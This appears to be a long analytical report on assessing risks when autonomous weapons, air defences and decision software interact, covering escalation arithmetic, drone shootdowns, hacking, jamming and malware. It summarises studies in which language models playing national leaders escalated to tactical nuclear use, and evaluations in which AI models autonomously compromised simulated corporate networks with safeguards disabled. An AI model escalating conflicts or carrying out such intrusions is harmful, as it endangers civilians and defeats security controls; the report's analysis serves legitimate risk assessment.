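The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are "normal", meaning that they follow from the design of a system however well people run it. He was describing systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and where failures spread too fast for anyone to intervene. Adding safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. The standby launchers fit this theory well, since commanders introduced them to prevent another shootdown and, if Hawley is right, the launchers helped to cause one.

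Other researchers study high-reliability organisations, such as nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, which run dangerous and complicated equipment with very few accidents. *Machine Failing* (2024) explains that this research emphasises deferring to expertise, learning from failures, and moving authority up or down the hierarchy as the situation requires. Some scholars have proposed the same practices for managing autonomous weapons.

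Hawley called the 2003 Patriot shootdowns normal accidents, but he also found that Patriot units lacked the habits of a high-reliability organisation. Training was short and relied on rote drills, and the Army moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. The shootdowns are therefore a poor test of Perrow's theory, because nobody knows how many aircraft a well-trained force would have shot down. Carriers are also an imperfect counterexample, because their crews can practise for months with equipment that stays much the same, while a software update can change the behaviour of a hundred munitions overnight.

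*Machine Failing* finds both theories too narrow for military systems that depend heavily on software, and draws attention to how armed forces buy and develop that software. Hawley's team likewise traced the Patriot crews' mistakes to decisions that designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years before.

For the hypothetical force, Perrow's concern with design should come before training. An officer needs time to act on a suspicion, and training cannot create that time if a hundred munitions dive at once. Launching them in waves gives the officer a pause, and training then determines whether the officer uses it well.

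### Research on interacting AI

Researchers have begun to study similar problems in civilian AI. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) examines emergent behaviour, which nobody can deduce from a system's components separately. The paper includes a taxonomy of the risks it found and two scenarios. In the first, about an electricity grid, AI agents that trade energy follow one another and make the market volatile, or keep prices high without any explicit agreement. In the second, about social welfare, interacting agents end up scoring citizens although nobody set out to build a scoring system.

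The herding scenario has a plausible military counterpart. Suppose each munition attacks the vehicle with the highest recognition score in its area, and passes every test when tested alone. If a hundred of them search the same valley, they may all attack the same lorry, and then the people who come to help.

The study does not show that this would happen. Its scenarios help find possible risks but do not measure how often they occur. Neither scenario is military, and Darius and colleagues treat risks as dependent on the field in which they arise. They also reserve "systemic" for harm to a large part of society, so most accidents in the invented force would not qualify. An assessor can use their patterns as a list of things to test for, but not as evidence that a particular force is dangerous.

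### Objections to the wider assessment

One objection to assessing systems together is the amount of work. A hundred units form 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs, and testing one pair a day would take more than thirteen years. There are also 161,700 possible groups of three.

The munitions are identical, however, so assessors can test each kind of pair instead of every pair. The invented force has only four kinds: two munitions, a munition and the battery, a munition and the tool, and the battery and the tool. This works less well for problems that depend on the number of munitions. Two may use the data link without trouble while a hundred overload it, so testers can try two, ten and then a hundred. If an important interaction remains untested, the force can leave those systems unconnected.

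Another objection is that nobody is responsible for the combined systems. This problem also arises outside armed forces. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current technical protocols can establish that an AI agent was technically authorised to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They also ask who resolves a conflict between agents in the same organisation.

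The Tornado case suggests that a force needs to do more than appoint an owner. One headquarters commanded both the air and land campaigns, and liaison staff worked between them, but McCarthy found that neither side seemed fully aware of what the other was doing. The owner needs the power to refuse a connection or delay an update, and has to hear about changes before they take effect.

Sceptics may also object that the causes are clear only in hindsight. Investigators can name eight contributory factors after an accident, but beforehand they might have listed hundreds without knowing which mattered. There is some evidence against this. The Defense Science Board noted that the identification system had performed badly in many exercises before the war. Hawley had also written a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automated air defence. By his own account, one of the Army's investigators later told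 him that the paper had predicted everything that happened, but it dealt with how people use automation, which is only part of what went wrong.

The best argument for the wider assessment may be that changes outside the weapon can save lives, and an assessment of the weapon alone would miss them. The research organisation CNA (2018) described how the international force in Afghanistan changed its procedures from 2009. Planners paid more attention to the risk to civilians, including by establishing what normal civilian activity looked like in an area. The available data suggested that civilian casualties fell without apparent harm to the missions.

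A wider assessment can also show that a weapon is less risky than it appears on its own. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* argues that many fears about autonomous weapons overlook the larger process in which armed forces use them, and that the risk behind those fears is low. That is reassuring only if the process works, and a larger process did not prevent the Patriot failures.

The hardest objection to answer is that there is no natural place to draw the boundary. The battery depends on the data link, the link on its power supply, and the power supply on a fuel lorry. Hawley's rule allows assessors to leave out the lorry if they have already tested what happens when the link fails, because the cause of the failure makes no difference to the battery. But the rule also brings in the enemy's drones, jammers and decoys, since they affect whether the battery fires. The force does not control these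 systems, so it cannot simply include them in its tests.

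## Assessing what happens when opposing systems meet

An army that doesn't have the enemy's systems on its test range has to use a substitute, such as captured equipment, a simulation, or its own personnel playing the enemy. Even a good substitute goes out of date when the opponent updates its software.

Secrecy makes this assessment harder, since each side hides information that both would need to predict how their systems will interact. Scharre points out that competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms, because an opponent who can predict how a system behaves can exploit it. If the enemy learned exactly what makes the battery fire, for example, they could use cheap decoys to make it use up its ammunition.

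An assessor can still ask how a clash might start and what would make it escalate. An essay on The Forge, an Australian defence website, lists three causes: the speed of automated decisions, machine errors that look deliberate, and the risks leaders take when no crew is in danger.

### Reactions faster than human decisions

Suppose one side's software launches a munition by mistake, the other side's software fires back, and the exchange continues without human approval. Let r be the average number of further attacks that each attack provokes. The first attack provokes an average of r attacks, those provoke r², and so on, so the average total is 1 + r + r² + r³ + … If r is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − r), which is five attacks at r = 0.8. If r is above 1, each round is larger on average than the one before.

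Suppose also that each round takes two seconds. An officer who needs two minutes to understand the situation and step in can't intervene until 60 rounds have passed.

| r | Average total if nobody intervenes | Average total after 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 19 |
| 1.1 | No limit | About 3,300 |

At r = 0.8, the exchange usually ends within 20 seconds, before the officer can intervene. At r = 1.1, two forces with a hundred munitions each would use them all in about a minute, which is also too fast for the officer to stop. People have more influence earlier, when they decide what each system may treat as an attack and how it may respond.

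When r is close to 1, a small error in estimating it can greatly change the predicted number of attacks. If an assessor estimates r at 0.9 but could be wrong by 0.15 in either direction, the true average could be anywhere from four attacks to unlimited. Nobody can measure r precisely without the enemy's system, so an assessor should be suspicious of any estimate just below 1.

The model leaves out a lot. It treats every attack as equal, although a commander might answer the loss of a drone by bombing an airbase. It holds r constant, although r would probably fall as munitions ran low and might rise once people had died. It also gives only averages. If the number of replies to each attack varies at random around 0.8 (following a Poisson distribution), about 45 per cent of first attacks get no reply, while a few exchanges run to dozens of attacks. The model also omits politicians, who might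 end the fighting or widen it.

### The comparison with the 2010 flash crash

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* notes that writers on this subject often warn of "flash wars". The name recalls the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent within minutes. According to Scharre, American regulators concluded that an automated program had started the fall by completing a sale in 20 minutes that would normally take hours. High-frequency trading programs then reacted, and prices dropped rapidly.

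Other researchers dispute that explanation, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. But analysts largely agree that automated trading at least made the crash worse. People supervised the market in principle, but the programs could do a lot of damage before anyone corrected them, and an officer who arrives after 60 rounds has the same problem.

War lacks a safeguard that financial markets have, which makes it more dangerous. After 2010, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price falls too quickly, and more than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. No regulator can halt two armies at once. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that a market crash costs only money.

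Market regulators also have many more small failures to study than militaries do, because a handful of circuit breakers trip on an average day. Rival forces may not meet until a crisis, and their first failure could be large.

War is probably safer than trading in another respect, because a munition has to fly to its target and can attack only once, while a trading program can sell again almost immediately. Physical limits like these would tend to lower r. The flash crash is good evidence that competing programs can act too fast for their supervisors to keep up, but we can't use it to estimate how large r would be between two armies.

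### Errors that look like attacks

The day after a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the battery and destroyed its radar, though nobody died. The pilot and the battery's crew were on the same side, and an enemy pilot would have had even less reason to suspect that the lock-on was a mistake.

The Forge's main example is the Vincennes's 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner, which killed all 290 people on board. The United States called it an accident. Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, called it a massacre and urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. The essay blames the ship's automated combat system, whereas Kahn and colleagues blame the crew. From Tehran, a system error, a crew error and a hacked weapon that appeared to attack on orders would all have looked the same. The essay documents decades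 of resentment over the airliner, but not an Iranian counterattack.

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. He thought a first strike of only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction instead. The alarm was false because the system's satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as launches.

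Petrov's reasoning depended on the small number of missiles. A common-cause failure would remove that clue. If one of the invented force's munitions crossed a border and dived on a lorry, the neighbouring state might accept that it had malfunctioned, but all hundred crossing together because of a shared defect would look like a planned attack. A defect that seems tolerable when assessors count only the expected deaths may therefore be much worse between two armed opponents.

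### Taking more risks when no crew is exposed

In 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone over the Strait of Hormuz. In 2023 a Russian fighter tried to dump fuel on the sensors of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and collided with it. The Forge attributes both incidents to moral hazard, which means taking bigger risks because someone else bears the consequences or because nobody's life seems to be at stake. On this account, Iranian and Russian commanders expected a mild response because the aircraft had no crew.

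President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike on Iran, then cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, partly because he thought it disproportionate. American forces instead carried out cyber-attacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries.

In February 2018, a single drone set off a longer exchange of strikes. Iran sent an armed drone from Syria into Israeli airspace, and Israel shot it down and bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid, so Israel struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The fighting ended after Russia intervened. Each step provoked another, although Israel's leaders, not software, made the decision to retaliate.

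The motives in these cases are largely guesswork, and none of the cases shows how often leaders act more boldly because no crew is at risk. Erik Lin-Greenberg used wargames and surveys to compare how militaries respond to losing a drone and losing a crewed aircraft in similar circumstances, and found that they tended to retaliate less severely for a drone. The cancelled strike on Iran also fits that finding.

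Both sides of this argument could be right. Suppose that using drones makes shootdowns three times as common but halves the chance that each one leads to retaliation. Retaliation then becomes one and a half times as common. If drones only doubled the number of shootdowns, the two effects would cancel out. An assessor needs to know how drones change both the number of shootdowns and the chance that each one leads to retaliation. Lin-Greenberg's work addresses only the chance of retaliation.

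The effect of autonomous weapons on decisions to start a war is no clearer. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation from the American research organisation's graduate school, modelled a confrontation between major powers over a third country and suggests that these weapons could make war more likely by improving the chance of winning, lowering the economic cost, or increasing the political benefits of fighting. The author considers none of these effects certain. Robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russian public support for a proposed intervention, which is some evidence against the idea that voters will back a war more readily if machines fight it.

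### RAND's wargame

Wargames let researchers watch people make these decisions in a simulated conflict. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, drew on a game about a conventional conflict between forces with AI and autonomous systems. The players could choose how autonomous their systems were.

The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed the autonomy settings to show resolve, much as a government might move a warship closer to a coast. Such a signal could be dangerous because opponents learn that a person is less likely to intervene, but not what will make the system fire. The study adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict.

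The game also suggested that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. A state shows commitment by putting its soldiers in danger, whereas an opponent may think it can destroy a drone without consequences. The loss of a drone is also easier to absorb because no soldiers are aboard.

One game can show that a kind of escalation is possible, but not that it is common. Even if speed caused escalation in only 1 game in 20, it could still do so in the first game. RAND presented the work as exploratory and recommended more wargames and evaluations of how likely each new system is to cause escalation.

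### Wargames with language models

In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, played the leaders of eight simulated countries while another model described the consequences of their actions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that all five models tested showed escalation, even from neutral starting conditions. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare.

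In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement, before seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

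Payne also built in accidents, in which the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was unintended. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from accidents that pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the action it had chosen. In one of these wars, the model had chosen a nuclear campaign that it described in its written reasoning as strictly limited to military targets.

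Players used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, so testing it only without a deadline would have made it look much safer than it was.

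These results are weaker evidence about real crises than the percentages suggest. The countries were fictional, every game had a winner, and players were sometimes told that the opportunity might not come again. Payne notes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios containing them. No people played the same games, so nobody knows how often they would have used nuclear weapons. A separate study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

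*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions instead of a game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and eight models gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most likely to choose nuclear use, at 1.9 per cent, but also the most likely to choose no escalation.

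The 1.9 per cent figure is per answer, while Payne's 95 per cent is per game, so the two can't be compared directly. An average game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 choices. If each independently had a 1.9 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, 45 per cent of games would include at least one. The remaining gap between 45 and 95 per cent may come from differences in the models and the options, or from having an opponent that responds.

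The benchmark also gives reason to doubt that any model has a fixed tendency to escalate. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The language a model reasons in can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) had nine models play a contest over an invented resource in which only one side had nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. A force that tested an imitation of its enemy's software in English could therefore misjudge how the real software behaves.

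None of these models controlled a weapon. The studies are most relevant to decision-support software that advises commanders over hours or days, and provide little evidence about how two batteries would react to each other within seconds.

### What one side can do alone

The simple model used the same r for both sides, but their responses may differ. Suppose the enemy answers each attack with two, while the invented force answers only four in every ten of the enemy's attacks. Each attack by the force then leads to an average of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 further attacks by the force, so the exchange dies out. If the force attacks first, it makes 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 attacks on average and the enemy makes 10. The force ends the exchange without the enemy's agreement, but suffers twice as many attacks as it makes.

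Experts in a wargame run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed aircraft and ships even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke the rules. They saw this as the best way to reduce the risk of accidents and of escalation driven by algorithms, Breaking Defense reported in 2024.

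The calculation assumes the enemy's behaviour stays the same, but an enemy that notices the restraint may become bolder. If it starts answering each attack with three, the product rises to 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and the exchange grows again. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and lost all four of its matches against other models, which learned that they could safely escalate. Armies might behave differently from these models, but a government should at least ask whether its restraint would invite attacks.

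The force can limit this danger by preventing its munitions from responding automatically while leaving the commander free to order a large response later. An enemy who provokes the force then still risks a deliberate counterattack but does not trigger an immediate one.

### Where a human pause helps, and what it costs

A pause is of little use when a missile is ten seconds from a ship. Shooting the missile down is also unlikely to provoke much of a response, partly because it has no crew. A counterattack on the launcher is riskier because it strikes enemy territory and may be a response to a false alarm. The invented force could therefore let the battery intercept rockets automatically but hold the munitions until the officer approves a strike on the launcher.

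The harm from a pause depends on how long the battery's missiles last. Suppose the enemy launcher fires one rocket every ten seconds, and the battery uses one of its 16 missiles on each rocket and stops nine in ten. During a two-minute pause, the enemy fires 12 rockets and 1.2 get through on average. During a five-minute pause, the enemy fires 30. On average, 1.6 of the first 16 get through, and so do all of the last 14 because the battery has run out of missiles. The total of 15.6 is 13 times as many as in the two-minute pause.

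With 14 more missiles, the figure for five minutes would fall to 3. The force can therefore give the officer some more time by adding missiles, or by assigning a second officer so that nobody has to study the launcher while watching a hundred munitions. It can also spread the munitions out so that a first strike doesn't destroy them while the officer is thinking.

A pause may also weaken deterrence. Payne cites experiments suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more credible because people have less control over them. An enemy who knows about the pause might try to finish an attack before it ends.

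These dangers are greatest with nuclear weapons. *Out of the Loop Again*, a 2025 paper by Schwartz and Horowitz, sets out the debate over nuclear automation. Hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave less time to respond to a first strike, so a state might hope to deter one by automating its retaliation. Very few scholars advocate this, and opponents point to the false alarms of the Cold War. In one of them, Petrov had only minutes to decide whether the warning was real. There was a hotline to Washington, but Scharre notes that an American denial would have proved little, since a government that had launched its missiles would also deny it.

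## Adding hacking and malware to the assessment

A government whose weapons attacked without orders might use the same hotline to blame hackers, and it might be right. Most of the failures considered so far were accidents, but an enemy who gets into the software, the data link or the factory can deliberately cause failures and choose when they happen. Assessors therefore have to count these failures differently from accidents.

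### Failures that someone chooses

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) describes cyber risk as depending on the threat (what an enemy intends and can do), the system's vulnerabilities, and the consequences of an attack. Tests on a range can reveal vulnerabilities but can't measure an enemy's intentions.

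The shared defect in the earlier example made all hundred munitions fail on 1 per cent of days. If one day decides the war, an accidental defect like this has a 1 in 100 chance of disabling them that day. Malware, which is software planted to do harm, could stay dormant all year and act on that day. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the enemy has planted it, the force has a 5 per cent chance of losing all hundred munitions on the deciding day.

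Clean flights are good evidence against an accidental defect. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the munition has a defect that makes it fail on 1 flight in 100. A munition with that defect has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 clean flights, so after 300 clean flights the assessor's estimate should fall to (0.05 × 0.05) ÷ (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95), or about 0.3 per cent.

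The 300 flights are no evidence against malware that waits for a signal from the enemy, because a munition with such malware passes them as reliably as one without it. An assessor who initially put the probability of such malware at 5 per cent should leave it there, whether there are 300 flights or 3,000.

Inspecting the software can lower the estimated probability that it contains planted code. If an inspection finds such code 80 per cent of the time when it is present, a clean result lowers a 5 per cent probability to (0.05 × 0.2) ÷ (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95), or about 1 per cent. Nobody knows the real detection rate, and it is probably lower for recognition software.

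Launching in waves also protects the force less against malware than against accidents. Malware could let the first ten munitions find real rocket launchers and act only after the officer has released the other ninety. An intruder who can redirect a munition can also choose the victim, such as a full bus, whereas an accident hits whatever vehicle happens to match the target profile.

The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 lists "enemy cyber-attacks or infiltration into the industrial supply chain" among the causes of a weapon's failure. Human Rights Watch noted that the list repeats the one from 2012. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, so a programme office can't dismiss a hacked munition as enemy action unrelated to the munition's design. The directive also requires more demanding tests when interference by "unauthorized parties"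 could do more harm.

### Where an attacker can get in

An attacker can compromise the invented force in at least five places, and the officer would see something different in each case.

| Part | What goes wrong | What the officer sees | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | A component or program arrives with hidden behaviour | A munition that works normally until the hidden behaviour starts | Inspection of parts and code, and records of who made them |
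| Training data | The recognition software learns the wrong lesson from altered pictures | A confident label that is wrong in the same way each time | Trials with pictures from a separate source |
| Sensors | The software correctly processes false readings | The same false readings | A different kind of sensor |
| Data link | Messages arrive late, altered or not at all | A frozen picture, or a munition that ignores an order | Proof of who sent each message, and confirmation from the munition |
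| Operator's display | The munition and the link work, but the screen is wrong | Whatever the attacker chooses | Information that doesn't pass through the same computers |

A false display is the most serious problem for anyone who relies on human approval. An officer might study a "launcher" for two minutes, compare its position with a map on the same screen, and approve an attack on what is actually a school bus. The officer would have had time, understood the munition and been free to refuse, but would have had no information independent of the display.

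Deliberately altered training data can be hard to tell from an honest mistake. In the earlier example, engineers accidentally taught the software to treat camouflage netting as a sign of a launcher. An enemy could cause the same fault by slipping similar pictures into the training data. The engineers would repair it the same way, but if an enemy was responsible, they would also have to look for other altered pictures.

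### What testers found in American weapons

GAO reviewed cyber tests that the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017. Nearly all the major weapon programmes that had reached operational testing had vulnerabilities serious enough to threaten their missions. In one test, two people took an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control of it. Another team took over the operators' terminals, where it could watch their screens in real time and manipulate the system. A third displayed a message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

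The operators often didn't notice the test teams. One team worked for several weeks without being detected, and operators missed another that was deliberately conspicuous. One system's alarm detected the intruders, but its users had learned to ignore it because it was always red. When testers rebooted another system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because it often crashed anyway. This matters for human control because an officer can't stop an attack that looks like a routine fault.

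GAO thought the tests probably missed most vulnerabilities. They usually lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system, whereas a determined enemy could spend months or years. The tests did not look for counterfeit parts, and they concentrated on individual systems, although an attacker can enter one system and move to others. In the invented force, an intruder might start with the target-nomination tool, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover. Officials could therefore approve the munition without examining the easiest way into it.

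These results may also overstate how vulnerable the weapons would be in use. The weapons were still in development, so engineers may have fixed some flaws before troops received them, although one programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. Some programme officials objected that the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Test organisations replied that this advantage made up for their shortage of time and money.

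GAO (2021) reported that the Pentagon was doing more cyber testing, but that some weapon contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when officials awarded them. Contractors are responsible only for what their contracts require.

GAO's latest *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer major programmes completed cyber assessments before important decisions than in the previous year. Among programmes on a faster route meant to take five years or less, 4 of 19 (21 per cent) had completed the recommended assessments or planned to do so before moving to another route, compared with 3 of 12 (25 per cent) the year before. Several programmes had tested later than the guidance recommended, or planned to.

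Most programmes also lack a strategy for "zero trust", the principle that a system should verify every user and device, including those already inside its network. Some told GAO that they had none because their weapon had no network connection. But GAO warned in 2018 that attackers could have other ways into weapons without a direct internet connection, such as through their radio and radar receivers.

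The 2026 figures measure when programmes test their weapons, so they don't show how easily someone could break into a current one or whether doing so would take more than an hour.

### AI models as attackers

The testers in GAO's examples mostly used basic tools. AI models can now carry out some attacks without a person directing each step. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this ability on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a task that AISI thought would take a person 20 hours.

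According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and another new model, GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded that trend. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

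Both results came from small, undefended networks that AISI gave the models access to at the start. AISI then built a harder test network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It had stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

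According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours, possibly for a single run. It also quotes AISI calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

For the test, however, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network, although it had automated protection. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

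It shows even less about military networks. The models attacked office-style Windows computers, not a munition with specialised hardware that an enemy might reach only by radio or during maintenance. They had to obtain an administrator's credentials, which is quite different from making a weapon attack a different target. AISI's published results don't include a test on a weapon or a classified network.

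AISI's tests are probably most relevant to the supply chain. A company that writes recognition software has office computers and research files, much like the imaginary company in Zero Energy. At $168 a run, attacking 50 such suppliers once each would cost $8,400 in computing, though the attacker would still need a way in and would have to avoid the suppliers' security staff. Real attacks may be harder than AISI's tests, which had no defenders, but the operators in GAO's examples failed to notice some attacks.

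### When the link fails

To call off an attack, a person needs a link to the weapon, and an enemy can jam or hack that link. Suppose jamming cuts off 40 of the hundred munitions while they circle over the valley, each with an hour of fuel left. Engineers must have already decided whether a munition that loses contact continues its mission, holds its fire and circles until contact returns, or aborts.

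| Rule | Jamming lasts 20 minutes | Jamming lasts an hour | What the enemy gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 40 munitions can attack beyond recall | The same | Little, unless it wants the force to hit civilians |
| Hold | The 40 lose a third of their remaining time, then resume | The 40 run out of fuel without attacking | A pause that lasts as long as the jamming |
| Abort | The 40 leave the mission | The same | Protection from 40 munitions after a few minutes' jamming |

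If the munitions continue and each has a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong vehicle, the expected toll is 40 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.8 civilian deaths. If the link had worked and the officer had stopped half the wrongful attacks, the toll would have been 0.4. In the farming valley, where a tenth of flights end in a wrongful attack, the expected toll is 8 without the link and 4 with it. The officer may also learn something that makes every strike wrong, such as a ceasefire or refugees entering the valley, and have no way to stop the munitions.

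Aborting avoids this, but it gives the enemy a cheap defence. If each munition costs $50,000 and destroys itself when it aborts, a jammer that makes 40 of them abort has destroyed $2 million worth. If they fly home instead, the force loses only the attack, provided its own air-defence battery doesn't mistake them for enemy drones.

The enemy will also adapt to the rule. Suppose it jammed one launch in ten when the munitions continued despite jamming. An assessor might then predict an average loss of 0.1 × 40 = 4 munitions per launch from aborting. Once the enemy learns that jamming makes the munitions abort, it may jam nine launches in ten, which would raise the average loss to 36.

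Holding seems the best default for munitions over a populated valley, because it keeps them from attacking unsupervised but lets them resume the mission after a short interruption. It fails against an enemy who can jam for an hour. A commander who expects such jamming could use the munitions only where nobody would need to recall them, or use another weapon.

The air-defence battery needs a different rule, because holding fire would leave the base undefended. It could keep intercepting rockets, which have no crew, but stop firing at aircraft. A cable to a nearby operator would also resist radio jamming, though a munition in flight can't use one. If the nomination tool loses its connection, it can stop making proposals.

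An earlier version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required that, if communications failed or deteriorated, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected. In the invented force, such a rule would let a munition finish attacking a launcher that the officer had chosen, but not look for another. The officer still couldn't call off the attack if the launcher turned out to be a crane.

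The 2023 text has no such clause. The omission may matter less than it appears to, because a weapon that selects new targets on its own counts as autonomous and would normally need senior approval. But the old clause applied only to semi-autonomous weapons. The current rule on breaking off an engagement depends on the intended time and area, not on contact with the operator, so a munition that loses contact and keeps attacking within those limits seems to comply.

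### When someone else uses the link

An intruder on the link can do more harm than a jammer. Suppose the officer can use the link to stop a dive or assign a new target, and stops half of all wrong dives. For a full launch, the link then saves 100 × 0.01 × 2 × 0.5 = 1 life on average. If an intruder used it to send all hundred munitions at civilian vehicles, 200 people would die. The link causes more deaths than it prevents if the chance of such a takeover exceeds about 1 in 200 per launch. In the farming valley, the link saves ten lives on average, so the threshold rises to about 1 in 20.

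Removing the link would prevent anyone from jamming it or breaking into it, but the officer could not recall a munition after launch. A more promising design would accept only messages that restrict what a munition may do. The officer could stop a munition or shrink its search area but could not give it a new target. An intruder could still stop the munitions or block a genuine order to stop, but couldn't use the link to redirect them. The force could no longer send munitions already in flight to a launcher that appears after takeoff.

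A force would still have to decide how strictly a munition should check a stop order. If the munition accepts any order that looks roughly right, the enemy can forge one and stop the attack without a jammer. If the check is very strict, the munition might reject a genuine order that interference has slightly corrupted. Obeying a false stop order wastes an attack, but losing a genuine one may get someone killed, so a force that mainly wants to protect civilians should accept some false stops. A commander defending a town against rockets might disagree.

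### Malware in an enemy's weapons

A state can also use hacking and malware against its opponent's weapons. This is appealing because malware that stops a rocket launcher from firing may harm nobody, whereas bombing the launcher could kill its crew and people living nearby. In 2019 the United States carried out a cyber-attack on Iran after cancelling an air strike.

However, malware may leave a weapon working but make it more likely to attack civilians. If an enemy has 50 munitions, each with a 1 per cent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle, the expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.5. If malware stops 45 of them but damages the recognition software in the other five, raising their error rate to 30 per cent, the expected number becomes 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. The danger to civilians has tripled even though the enemy has lost nine-tenths of its munitions.

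A weapon may also become more dangerous while working as designed. The enemy's battery, like the invented force's, may be set to treat unidentified aircraft as hostile when it loses its link to headquarters. Malware that cuts the link could then cause the battery to fire at an airliner. The people who wrote the malware might not know about the setting because they couldn't test their work on the real battery.

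Malware that stops a weapon from firing is therefore safer than malware that interferes with how the weapon recognises targets, though developers can't be certain which kind they have made. Planners should compare the malware with the strike it would replace, including the chance that the malware fails or spreads to other equipment. Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it does not require senior review of such malware, even if the malware acts by itself.

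Planting malware can leave a state's own weapons less secure. GAO noted that many American weapons use commercial and open-source software. If a state finds a flaw in a program that both its own weapons and an enemy's use, it must either repair its own copy, which may alert the enemy, or leave the flaw in both. Keeping the flaw secret leaves the state's own weapons exposed if someone else finds it.

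### Telling a hacked attack from an ordered one

Suppose one of the force's munitions crosses a border and destroys a lorry, and the force's government says the munition was hacked. The neighbouring government initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of this. A government whose munition had been hacked would say so 90 per cent of the time, but one that had ordered the attack might make the same claim 60 per cent of the time. After hearing the claim, the neighbour should raise its estimate only to (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6), or 27 per cent.

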